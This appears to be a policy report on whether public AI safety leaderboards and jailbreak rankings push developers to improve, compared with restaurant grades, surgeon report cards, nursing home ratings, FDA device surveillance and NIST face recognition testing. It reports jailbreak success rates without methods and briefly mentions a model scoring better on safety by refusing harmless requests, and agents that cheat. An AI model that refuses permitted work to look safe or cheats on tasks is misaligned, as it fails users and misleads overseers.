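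The later fall is harder to interpret because the average could have dropped without any company becoming more secretive. The 2025 edition introduced 55 new items, altered 36 and left nine unchanged. It also added four companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Six companies didn't submit reports, so the researchers had to look for the information themselves, with help from an AI agent.

Some companies, however, became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and Mistral's fell by 37 points. Neither fall can be measured precisely because so few items stayed the same, but they don't suggest that either company feared a bad score.

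Wan and colleagues think large developers want to avoid the bottom of the table but have little reason to reach the top. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. IBM scored 95, so not every company needs secrecy for technical or commercial reasons. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may have staff who check suppliers' documents. This could explain their scores, but all three also submitted reports.

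Companies were also selective about what they disclosed. Before or at release, 12 of the 13 companies published results from tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published results from tests of risks. Capability results help sell a model, as Wan and colleagues point out, while risk results could help someone sue its developer.

The index may have had more influence by shaping legislation than by embarrassing companies. Wan and colleagues report that the first edition contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and to a bill in the US Congress. The Act's requirements are harder for a company to ignore than its score.

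Published grades that cover safety more broadly haven't risen steadily either. The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies in both winter 2025 and July 2026. Meta's grade rose from D to D+, three stayed the same, and four fell, including xAI's, which went from D to F. The reviewers may have become stricter, which would hide some improvement.

### Google and SpaceXAI after July

FAR.AI's ranking put SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 last and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro second to last. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told a journalist that the results did not comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Shah added that Google constantly works to improve its safeguards. SpaceXAI did not respond to the journalist's request for comment. Anthropic, whose model had resisted every attack, said that the findings reflected its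 sustained investment.

On 21 September, less than eight weeks after the ranking came out, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced "an entirely new safeguard stack" and the best resistance to jailbreaks that the company had measured. This would be consistent with a successful response to a bad score, but the announcement doesn't mention FAR.AI, and the work may have begun before July. SpaceXAI also relied on its own figures, including a test called HackerBench, in which 3.3% of risky cyber requests got through. Someone would have to run FAR.AI's attacks on Grok 4.7 to find out whether they still work, and even a large improvement wouldn't show why SpaceXAI had made it.

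There is no public evidence that Google changed its safeguards because of the ranking. In November, Gray Swan broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards in 5.7% of single attempts for chemical weapons, about four times GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, and in 6.2% for biological weapons, about twice Astra's rate. Google was still well behind its competitor on this test, but the results can't show whether it has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Gray Swan and FAR.AI use different attacks.

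An earlier FAR.AI project, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), compares results over time more directly. It tested whether new models would argue for things such as joining a violent movement. Like the face analysis study, it retested the same companies, but this time the results were mixed. GPT and Claude models had improved since the previous round and almost never complied, while Gemini had become worse. The study had no comparison group of companies that the previous round hadn't named, so the two that improved might have done so anyway.

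FAR.AI's own chief executive, Adam Gleave, doesn't expect publicity to be enough. He called relying on AI companies to regulate themselves "nonsense" and complained that restaurants are more heavily regulated than AI models.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants are the standard example of disclosure that works. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C in the window, based on inspectors' scores. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

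The last finding has not held up well. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital records and reports of diseases that doctors must report to the authorities. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards whatever restaurants did. Ho and colleagues found the same apparent benefit when they ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

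Their result doesn't show whether diners used the grades or kitchens became somewhat cleaner. Higher inspection scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors can become more lenient once a low grade costs a restaurant money. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) showed that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A.

The uncertainty is discouraging for AI, because restaurants suit disclosure about as well as any business could. The grade is one letter on the door, the person reading it is the one who might get ill, and there is often another restaurant nearby. The grades also always had a regulator behind them. The county employed the inspectors, made restaurants post their grades and could close a dirty kitchen.

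### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because a surgeon who takes difficult cases will have more patients die.

Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away ten of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2.0% even though the surgery is no better. A perfect adjustment for risk would remove this advantage, but surgeons can see signs of frailty that the official formula leaves out.

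David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite looked for this behaviour in *Is More Information Better?* (2003), using national records of elderly heart patients. They found that after the report cards appeared, surgery in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Patients were also better matched with hospitals, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest patients, at least in the short run.

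Defenders of the report cards point to New York's risk-adjusted death rate, which fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992, according to Edward Hannan and colleagues. But William Ghali and colleagues found a similar decline in Massachusetts, which published no such reports. If Dranove and colleagues are right, part of New York's improvement came from doctors and hospitals choosing healthier patients. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that scores better on safety because it refuses harmless requests.

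Few patients seem to have used the information. Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed 474 Pennsylvania heart surgery patients, and only 12% had known about the report before their operation. Fewer than 1% both knew their hospital's or surgeon's rating and said it had mattered much to their choice.

Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler (2005) found that Wisconsin hospitals named in a public report improved their obstetric care more than hospitals that received a private report or none. Market shares hardly changed, so the hospitals probably improved out of concern for their reputations, much as the face analysis companies seem to have done.

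### Nursing homes that supplied their own figures

The US government has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since December 2008, and families responded to the ratings. Rachel Werner, Tamara Konetzka and Daniel Polsky (2016) found that one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. Families therefore completed the first four steps.

Many nursing homes gave inaccurate data for their public ratings. Government inspectors supplied part of the rating, but for years the homes reported their own staffing and most of the information about residents' health. In *Winning at All Costs* (2018), Xu Han, Niam Yaraghi and Ram Gopal estimated that at least 6% of Californian homes were inflating their figures. Underreporting of injuries was much more common. Prachi Sanghavi, Shengyuan Pan and Daryl Caudry (2020) used hospital bills to identify 150,828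 serious falls among residents, and found that the homes had reported only 57.5% of them. Some of the omissions may have been careless, but they still helped the homes' ratings.

In 2018 the government began calculating nursing homes' staffing ratings from payroll records, which it could do because it had the power to demand them. Kaiser Health News found that about seven in ten homes had lower staffing on the payroll records than under the old method, and that the average fell by 12%.

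FAR.AI and Gray Swan avoid this problem by running their own tests. Scorecards that depend on companies' answers to questions still have it, as would a leaderboard that republished results from developers' safety reports.

### Whether misuse meets the conditions

Publicity worked best where an outsider did the measuring, the company could fix the fault cheaply, and the fix improved the product for paying customers. Gender Shades met all three conditions. Outsiders also run public tests of misuse safeguards, and the faults they find are arguably cheap to fix, since FAR.AI found that every weakness it identified already had a known defence. But fixing those faults does not improve the product for paying customers.

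Companies can also respond to people who aren't customers. American factories have had to disclose their releases of toxic chemicals since the late 1980s, and most of the people at risk live nearby. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most after the disclosures later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. However, the factories supplied the figures themselves, and Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) found that air monitors didn't always record the reductions that factories claimed. Investors might react to a jailbreak score in the same way, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

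Reputation may therefore be enough to get a developer to improve its safeguards if it wants to be known for safety or is embarrassed to be last. It is much less reliable for developers that advertise how little their models refuse, or that have already received several bad grades without changing course. Attackers will look for those developers, so the danger could remain almost as great even if safeguards improve on average across the industry.

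Governments have more reason than other customers to care about misuse scores, because their citizens are the potential victims. But reaching developers that don't sell to governments would require a rule that applies to everyone who puts such a model on the market.

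## What the FDA does after a medical device is on sale

American law requires any company that sells a medical device, whether a hip implant or a program that reads brain scans, to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the device may have killed or seriously injured someone. This reporting is part of postmarket surveillance, the collection and review of safety evidence about a product after it goes on sale. Both postmarket surveillance and continuously updated leaderboards cover products that people already use, but the FDA, unlike a leaderboard's operator, can demand evidence and force a product off the market.

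### Who has to report, and how quickly

The deadlines in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* depend on who learns of the problem and how serious it is.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | An event that calls for urgent action to protect the public, or that the FDA has singled out | FDA | 5 working days |
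| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or clinic | A serious injury | Manufacturer | 10 working days |

Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, and doctors' offices are exempt from all reporting. Every deadline runs from the day the company or hospital becomes aware of the event, so a company doesn't have to report an event it never learns about. To make it harder for companies to ignore bad news, the rules require them to keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and to assess whether each describes a reportable event.

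The reports go into a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Doctors and patients can also submit reports, according to the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience*. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* counted 5.1 million reports for 2015 to 2019, or about a million a year.

However many reports MAUDE collects, they can't show how often a device fails, because the database doesn't record how often the device is used. If MAUDE has 40 reports about a glucose meter that patients used 100,000 times and four about another that they used 1,000 times, the second meter has ten times the reported failure rate. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the missing usage figures among the database's limitations, along with under-reporting and the lack of any check that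 the device caused the event. Still, the FDA can use a worrying cluster of reports as a reason to question the manufacturer, inspect its factory or order a study.

### Ordering a study

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a device that is already on sale. The power covers moderate-risk and high-risk devices if a failure would probably have serious health consequences, if the device stays in the body for more than a year, if it keeps people alive outside a hospital, or if many children use it. The manufacturer has to propose a plan within 30 days, pay for the study and collect the data. If it doesn't comply, selling the device becomes illegal. (The statute reserves the term "postmarket surveillance" for this activity, a narrower meaning that the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) distinguishes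 from the everyday one.)

When the FDA orders companies to study a device already on sale, they may stop selling it instead. Starting in 2012, the FDA sent 131 such orders to 34 makers of surgical mesh for repairing prolapsed pelvic organs through the vagina, and most of them stopped selling the mesh. In April 2019 the FDA told the last two companies to stop as well, because they hadn't shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.

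Other studies run late. In October 2015, after outbreaks of drug-resistant infection, the FDA ordered the three makers of duodenoscopes, flexible tubes that doctors pass into the small intestine, to study whether hospitals could clean them properly. In March 2018 it sent warning letters to all three because they had fallen behind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 392 studies ordered under section 522 between May 2008 and February 2015. By the end of that period 88% were inactive, often because a company had merged several orders into one study or stopped selling the device, and very few were complete.

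A similar power over AI developers would need much shorter deadlines. OpenAI's Sol changed three times in 19 weeks, so a study that took two years to start would describe a model that few people still used.

### Inspections and recalls

FDA inspectors can enter a manufacturer's premises and read its complaint files to find events the company should have reported. Since 2017 the agency has chosen which device factories to inspect based on risk, instead of trying to visit each maker of moderate-risk and high-risk devices every two years. If inspectors find violations, the FDA can send a warning letter. If the company still doesn't fix them, the agency can ask a court to seize products or halt production.

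Companies usually start recalls themselves. If a company refuses to recall a dangerous device, the FDA may order it to, according to *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. A recall can leave the device in use. For software, it is often a patch, or a notice to avoid a certain function until the patch is ready.

### Sentinel

The FDA uses Sentinel, a system mainly for drugs, to look for problems without waiting for anyone to report them. Insurers and health systems keep their own records and store a copy in a common format. The FDA sends them all the same query, and they run it and return totals rather than individual patients' files. The agency can find out, for instance, how many people had a stroke within 90 days of starting a certain drug, and compare them with people who started a different drug. Sentinel therefore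 shows how many people used a product, which MAUDE does not. If the results suggest a drug is harmful, the FDA can change its label, warn doctors or require further study.

Drug manufacturers don't supply this evidence, so they can't delay it or leave things out. But the system depends on records that identify the product. An insurance claim shows which drug a pharmacist dispensed, but it seldom shows which model of device a surgeon used, let alone which version of a program analyzed a scan. RAPS's *Study calls for proactive surveillance* reports that researchers wanted similar automatic collection for devices and thought a newer project, the National Evaluation System for Health Technology, might provide it.

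### How much goes unreported

Many staff who see a device harm a patient never report it. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey*, which pools surveys of health professionals in several countries, estimates that 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device and 17% had ever reported one. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap, because results varied widely between surveys and the two estimates come from slightly different sets of surveys.

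Manufacturers know their duties better than nurses do, but they often miss the deadline too. Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4 million reports that manufacturers filed from 2019 to 2022. About 71% reached the FDA within 30 days, nearly 14% were late, and the rest had no usable date. In the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse events, study says* (2025), an author of the study says a member of the public would find it very difficult to follow a device's safety in real time.

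From 2000 until 2019, the FDA let makers of certain devices with well-known risks report failures to it in private spreadsheets instead of public reports, except when a patient had died. According to Medical Technology's *Hidden figures* (2019), makers had reported 1.1 million failures this way since 2016, and even a former FDA commissioner had reportedly not known of the scheme.

### AI devices and their thin record

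The FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, most of them for radiology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). By December the number was above 1,600, according to Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026). As of June, none appeared to use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Most had come through a route called 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

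That route doesn't require a new trial on patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time. Researchers had measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions for only three devices. Because so little is known when the devices go on sale, more remains to be discovered through surveillance afterwards.

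MAUDE so far contains few reports on AI devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched it for 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 and found reports on only 52. Companies had recalled 43 of the 903, and 29 of those 43 had no report in MAUDE. Even after the researchers added safety notices from 18 European countries, 22 of the recalled devices had neither a report nor a notice. The search went by product name and may have missed some reports. But companies seem to have found many of the faults behind these recalls through their own testing or through complaints that never became public reports, and anyone watching MAUDE for early warnings would have missed at least about half of the recalls.

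The reports that do exist are often too vague to use. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. None of the reports had an entry for where the event happened, 32% gave no date, and 73% didn't state whether a health professional had sent them. The same fields were also often blank in reports on devices in general, but less so. Two reports recorded a death, and in both cases the family had told the company that the device wasn't to blame.

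Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. That seems too high, because the four largest of the 20 product categories in their table add up to 82%. Still, a machine for identifying microbes and a glucose meter that works with a phone account for nearly two thirds of the reports. People may use these products more than the others, or their makers may be more conscientious about reporting, so the counts don't necessarily mean that either product is bad.

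A more basic problem is that the form is for reporting a malfunction, an injury or a death. A program that was accurate on the patients in its training data but is less accurate on a different hospital's patients hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, since it works exactly as it did on the day it was cleared. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's categories don't fit such failures.

Recalls are better evidence than reports because someone has confirmed a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. The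 odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, since companies that skip it may also be careless in other ways.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported harmful events and 5.8% were recalled, both lower shares than for other 510(k) devices. AI devices might be safer, but these figures are weak evidence of that because their failures can be harder to notice. A surgeon can see that a catheter has snapped, whereas a doctor who never learns that a program missed a tumour has nothing to report.

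### Agreeing changes in advance

Device law is designed for products that stay roughly as they were when the FDA reviewed them. A significant change usually requires a new application, which is slow and expensive. For AI, this requirement can be worse than no rule at all if it discourages a company from fixing a program that has gone out of date. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that makers of only 2% of authorised AI devices had reported updating them with new data. Chatbots have the opposite problem, because their versions change often.

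Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make them and how it will test the results. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow the plan without applying again. The maker of a program that finds blood clots on lung scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise not to release any version that finds fewer than 90% of the clots in a set of test scans. It could release a retrained version that found 92%. It would have to apply again before selling the program as a detector of pneumonia, because a plan can't cover a change in what the device is for.

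A living leaderboard has no equivalent, because its operator can't make a developer promise anything before an update, but a regulator could use a leaderboard's tests in such a plan. For example, a developer might agree in advance to release an update only if the updated system still passed a named edition of a jailbreak test.

The plan covers updates the manufacturer chooses to make. It doesn't ensure that anyone will notice when an update is necessary. González and colleagues point out that the rules didn't specify who should detect a decline in performance or what counts as one.

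### The 2025 request for comment

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) states that makers of AI devices mostly test them on old data or with "static benchmarks", which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It explains that performance can drift when a hospital's patients, equipment or habits change. The agency asked the public what hospitals and manufacturers measure, where they get the data, what makes them investigate, and what they do if a device performs worse than before.

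The FDA's criticism also applies to leaderboards. An operator may update the table every day, but each score still comes from test items written or collected beforehand, and frequent updates don't make those items more like what happens in a hospital.

The FDA received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive, a trade publication, summarised the disagreements. Manufacturers' groups opposed requiring monitoring for every AI device. AdvaMed, the largest, wrote that the answer is "not to build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI" but to use the quality rules companies already follow (quoted in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that programs that don't change by themselves might not need special monitoring.

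AdvaMed is probably right that one set of duties wouldn't suit every device, since a program that measures bone age doesn't need the same attention as one that looks for strokes. The manufacturers association's argument is weaker, because a program that never changes can't adapt to a new scanner or a new group of patients, which makes it vulnerable to the kind of drift the FDA described. The existing quality rules depend largely on complaints, and drift is hard to complain about because it is hard to notice.

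Hospitals agreed that AI devices need monitoring and said manufacturers should do it. The American Hospital Association pointed out that small rural hospitals may not have the staff. But hospitals have the patients' records and manufacturers have the program, so neither can monitor the devices well alone. Patients asked for public results and for notice when a model changes.

### What the FDA has done since

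The request hasn't yet led to a general duty to monitor. Congress told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment, and to report within 90 days of the 2026 budget. The agency also asked about monitoring in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). In that paper, it sorts devices by how independently they act and how much damage a wrong answer would do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the general approach (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). By autumn 2027, the FDA plans to finish its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime and to draft guidance on generative AI (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026).

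The FDA's most practical step is a contract with ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor how AI devices perform in real use. According to Yesil, it will analyse 12 months of data from volunteer hospitals and publish interactive dashboards, but recruitment of the hospitals will run until March 2027. If the dashboards compare named products, they will be close to a living leaderboard, but commissioned by a regulator and based on results from patients instead of test questions. ECRI also runs a voluntary network for reporting problems with devices, which it extended to AI errors in August (ECRI, 2026).

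### The two systems compared

| | FDA surveillance of devices | Living leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Somebody notices harm or a fault, or the FDA orders a study or an inspection | A new model or a revised test |
| Data source | Patients in ordinary care | Test questions and staged tasks |
| Denominator | Missing from MAUDE; known in Sentinel and in well-run studies | Known exactly, but it counts test attempts and not real uses |
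| Duty to report | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals, with deadlines | Nobody |
| Version control | Significant changes need a new application or an accepted plan | The operator relies on the name the developer gives the model |
| Power to remove | The FDA can order a recall or go to court | None |

A leaderboard's operator counts every attempt, so it can calculate how often a system fails. Failure rates can't be calculated from MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse event reports for devices, because it doesn't record how many times each device was used. However, a MAUDE report usually concerns a real patient, whereas a leaderboard's tests may not resemble real use.

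### A program that gets worse at one hospital

Suppose a hospital uses a program that checks chest scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. About 25 patients a month have one. The program finds 90% of the clots, as it did in tests before the FDA cleared it, so it misses two or three a month. Then the hospital buys a new scanner whose images look slightly different, and the program finds only 70%, missing seven or eight a month. Radiologists also read every scan, and they catch most of what the program misses.

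The reporting rules would probably not reveal this. The staff already know that the program misses some clots, so they may not notice when it misses a few more. If a patient dies or suffers a serious injury, the hospital has to report the event only if somebody suspects the program. The manufacturer's 30 days to report don't begin until it learns of the event. Even if three reports reached MAUDE, a reader couldn't tell that they came from the same hospital if the location was blank, as it was in all the reports Babic and colleagues examined.

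The FDA's more active tools would do little better. In a section 522 study covering 200 similar hospitals, the average detection rate would fall only from 90% to 89.9%, so the study would reveal the problem only if it reported each hospital separately. Sentinel's records would show which patients had clots but probably not which program had read their scans. An inspector visiting the manufacturer would find no complaints on file.

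A leaderboard wouldn't reveal the problem either, because its operator would run the same program on the same stored scans and get the same 90% score every time.

The hospital could find the problem by comparing the program's answers with the radiologists' final reports. If it investigated whenever the program missed six or more of the month's 25 clots, it would have a false alarm in about 3% of months while the program was working properly. After the scanner changed, the hospital would have an 81% chance of noticing the problem within a month and a 96% chance within two. ECRI's new system could do the same for hospitals that take part.

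This works only if the radiologists look for clots themselves. If they have come to rely on the program, they will miss the same clots and the comparison won't show a problem. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, doubts that a nominal human check gives much protection and wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to switch a device off. In this case the hospital could stop using the program the same day, and the manufacturer could retrain it on the new images if its change control plan allowed that. The FDA could order a recall if the program was dangerous and the manufacturer wouldn't act, but it would have little reason to do so over a fault at one hospital.

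If the manufacturer had instead released a bad update to every hospital, a tester with 1,000 stored scans of clots would immediately see the detection rate drop from 90% to 70%, perhaps before anyone had reported an injury. Repeated testing therefore works well for finding faults in the product itself, and on-site monitoring for finding faults that depend on where people use it. Likewise, when a company connects a general-purpose model to its own files and tools, a leaderboard should be able to catch a weakness in the model but not one that arises from the company's set-up.

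### Where the analogy breaks down

A medical device has a stated intended use. The clot detector's maker has told the FDA which scans it reads, which disease it looks for and how often it is right, so a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% is clearly a decline. People use a general-purpose model to write poems, repair software and ask about chest pain, and nobody has stated how well it should do any of these. The FDA's authority over software also depends on intended use, because software must meet the legal definition of a device, which depends mainly on the purpose for which the company offers it. The developer of a general chatbot therefore usually doesn't have to report to the FDA when the chatbot gives a patient bad advice.

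The FDA also had a chance to examine most AI devices before they went on sale, whereas many general-purpose models reach the public without any official review. This difference is smaller than it looks, because few AI devices had been tested for their effect on patients' outcomes. But even a limited review gives the FDA a product description and test results to compare with later evidence.

Reporting also depends on someone noticing the harm and having a reason to report it. Hospital staff are trained to notice harm, and the law requires their employers to report some of it. A criminal who gets useful advice about explosives from a chatbot won't report it, and the victims may never find out that a model was involved. Reports are therefore least useful for deliberate misuse, which FAR.AI and Gray Swan can test for before anyone is harmed. Reports should be more useful for agents that cheat,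 since customers can often see the damage.

Device surveillance in its present form would also be too slow for AI. The recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues had been on the market for a median of 458 days before recall. Many general-purpose models have one or two successors by then.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers could do better than a device maker in two ways. It can correct a fault for all its customers at once. It can also count every request, so the monitoring data that a regulator could demand would include the total number of uses, which MAUDE lacks.

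## Two public rankings that governments have relied on

The FDA can demand its own evidence about medical devices, but other authorities have relied on scores that someone else publishes and updates, much as they would with an AI leaderboard. In the United States, NIST ranks face recognition programs, and state and federal agencies have drawn on the results. Private credit-rating agencies grade bonds, and from 1975 federal rules used those grades to help set how much capital financial companies had to hold.

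### How NIST tests face recognition

A face recognition program gives two photos a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. One-to-one matching, such as a passport check, compares a person with one stored photo. One-to-many matching, which police use to identify an unknown suspect from a picture, searches a whole database. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person.

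Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photos from government files, such as visa applications, border crossings and police mugshots. The largest set had 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, 2018). The photos stay with NIST, so developers never see them and can't log them the way AI companies can log testers' questions.

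The contract that developers sign also prevents selective disclosure. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, NIST publishes every result under the developer's name, and a developer can withdraw only before NIST receives the software. A company therefore couldn't test 27 variants in private and publish only the best, as Meta could on Arena. It also couldn't test that many, because NIST limits developers to one submission every four months in each of the main tests, according to its programme page, *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated in 2025). With only three submissions a year, developers learn little about the hidden photos from their scores.

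NIST used to run its face recognition tests in occasional rounds. Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test* describes its switch to continuous testing in 2017. By March 2026 the one-to-one ranking covered more than 350 programs, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. NIST's *FRTE/FATE/IREX Submission Form* also lists evaluations involving masked faces, twins and age estimation.

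### Error rates for different groups in 2019

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) contains NIST's best-known results. It compares error rates across demographic groups for 189 programs from 99 developers, tested on 18.27 million images.

Most programs made more mistakes with some groups than with others. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On photos from immigration applications, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. But several programs developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. On American mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false positives than men, and children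 and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

These figures describe software at least seven years old. Even then, some of the most accurate search programs had no detectable difference in false positives, so a buyer who read the individual results could have avoided much of the problem.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, pointed out that only four of 116 programs tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any group. A hundredfold difference between groups can therefore be a difference between two small rates. But a rate that is tolerable for a single comparison can be far too high for a search. One of the FBI databases that NIST used holds 1.6 million mugshots. If a search were simply 1.6 million separate comparisons, a false match rate of 1% would produce 16,000 wrong matches. A rate of one in a million would produce one or two, and a group with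 a rate 100 times higher would get about 160. Search programs can do better than this by using information from the whole database, but a good one-to-one score doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Virginia's 98% rule

In 2022 Virginia became the first state to require NIST testing of the face recognition programs its police use, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022). Virginia's rule is the closest precedent for FAR.AI's suggestion that governments require a minimum leaderboard result before buying a system.

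The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* allowed the state's purchasing division to approve a program only if it had at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant NIST datasets, and "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Vendors had to supply new NIST results every year.

The 98% mark measures how often a program finds the right person when there is one to find. It puts no limit on false positives, which can send police after someone innocent and which varied most between groups in 2019. The second condition could have covered them, but the law gave no number for "minimal". The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for prosecutors and police, describes the requirement as 98% across all demographic groups, which isn't in the statute.

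*Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticized the law for letting a program qualify on a single dataset. The purchasing division was stricter. According to the Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), every program on the division's approved list had reached 98% on at least five one-to-one datasets or three one-to-many datasets. A program could still qualify on one-to-one results alone, although police mostly use face recognition to search databases.

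The mark was also easy to reach by the time the law expired. In the March 2026 ranking, a new program from the company Iris ID placed 112th at best, on border photos. It failed to match only 1.08% of genuine pairs in that test, so it would have comfortably passed the 98% mark there. A fixed pass mark needs regular revision when the whole field is improving, but Virginia's legislature had written this one into a statute.

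Changing software versions were also a problem in Virginia. The division told police to confirm with the vendor that they were using the version NIST had tested. But *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2025) cites the State Police's annual report for 2022, which described software that updated itself during routine maintenance. An officer could therefore have confirmed the version one week and used a different one the next.

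It is unknown whether the rule made policing safer, because hardly any police used face recognition. No Virginia police department reported using it in 2023 or 2024, though three of 154 said in a survey that they had. The most common reason for not considering it was money. The law expired on 1 July 2026. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* now bans buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it, regardless of the program's score.

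### A false advertising case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, used the same ranking to challenge a company's marketing claims. IntelliVision, a California company, advertised face recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias" and told business customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, announced in December 2024, the FTC said that the company's programs were not among NIST's 100 best in December 2023, measured by how often they failed to match photos of the same person. NIST's results also showed error rates that differed by sex and region of birth.

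The ranking was good evidence here because the company had made a claim about its rank. It would have been poor evidence that the software was bad, since a program outside the top 100 can still miss very few faces, as Iris ID's did. The FTC also had evidence that no ranking could supply, alleging that IntelliVision had trained its software on photos of about 100,000 people, though it had advertised using millions of faces. Ferguson (2024) cited both the ranking and the training data in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

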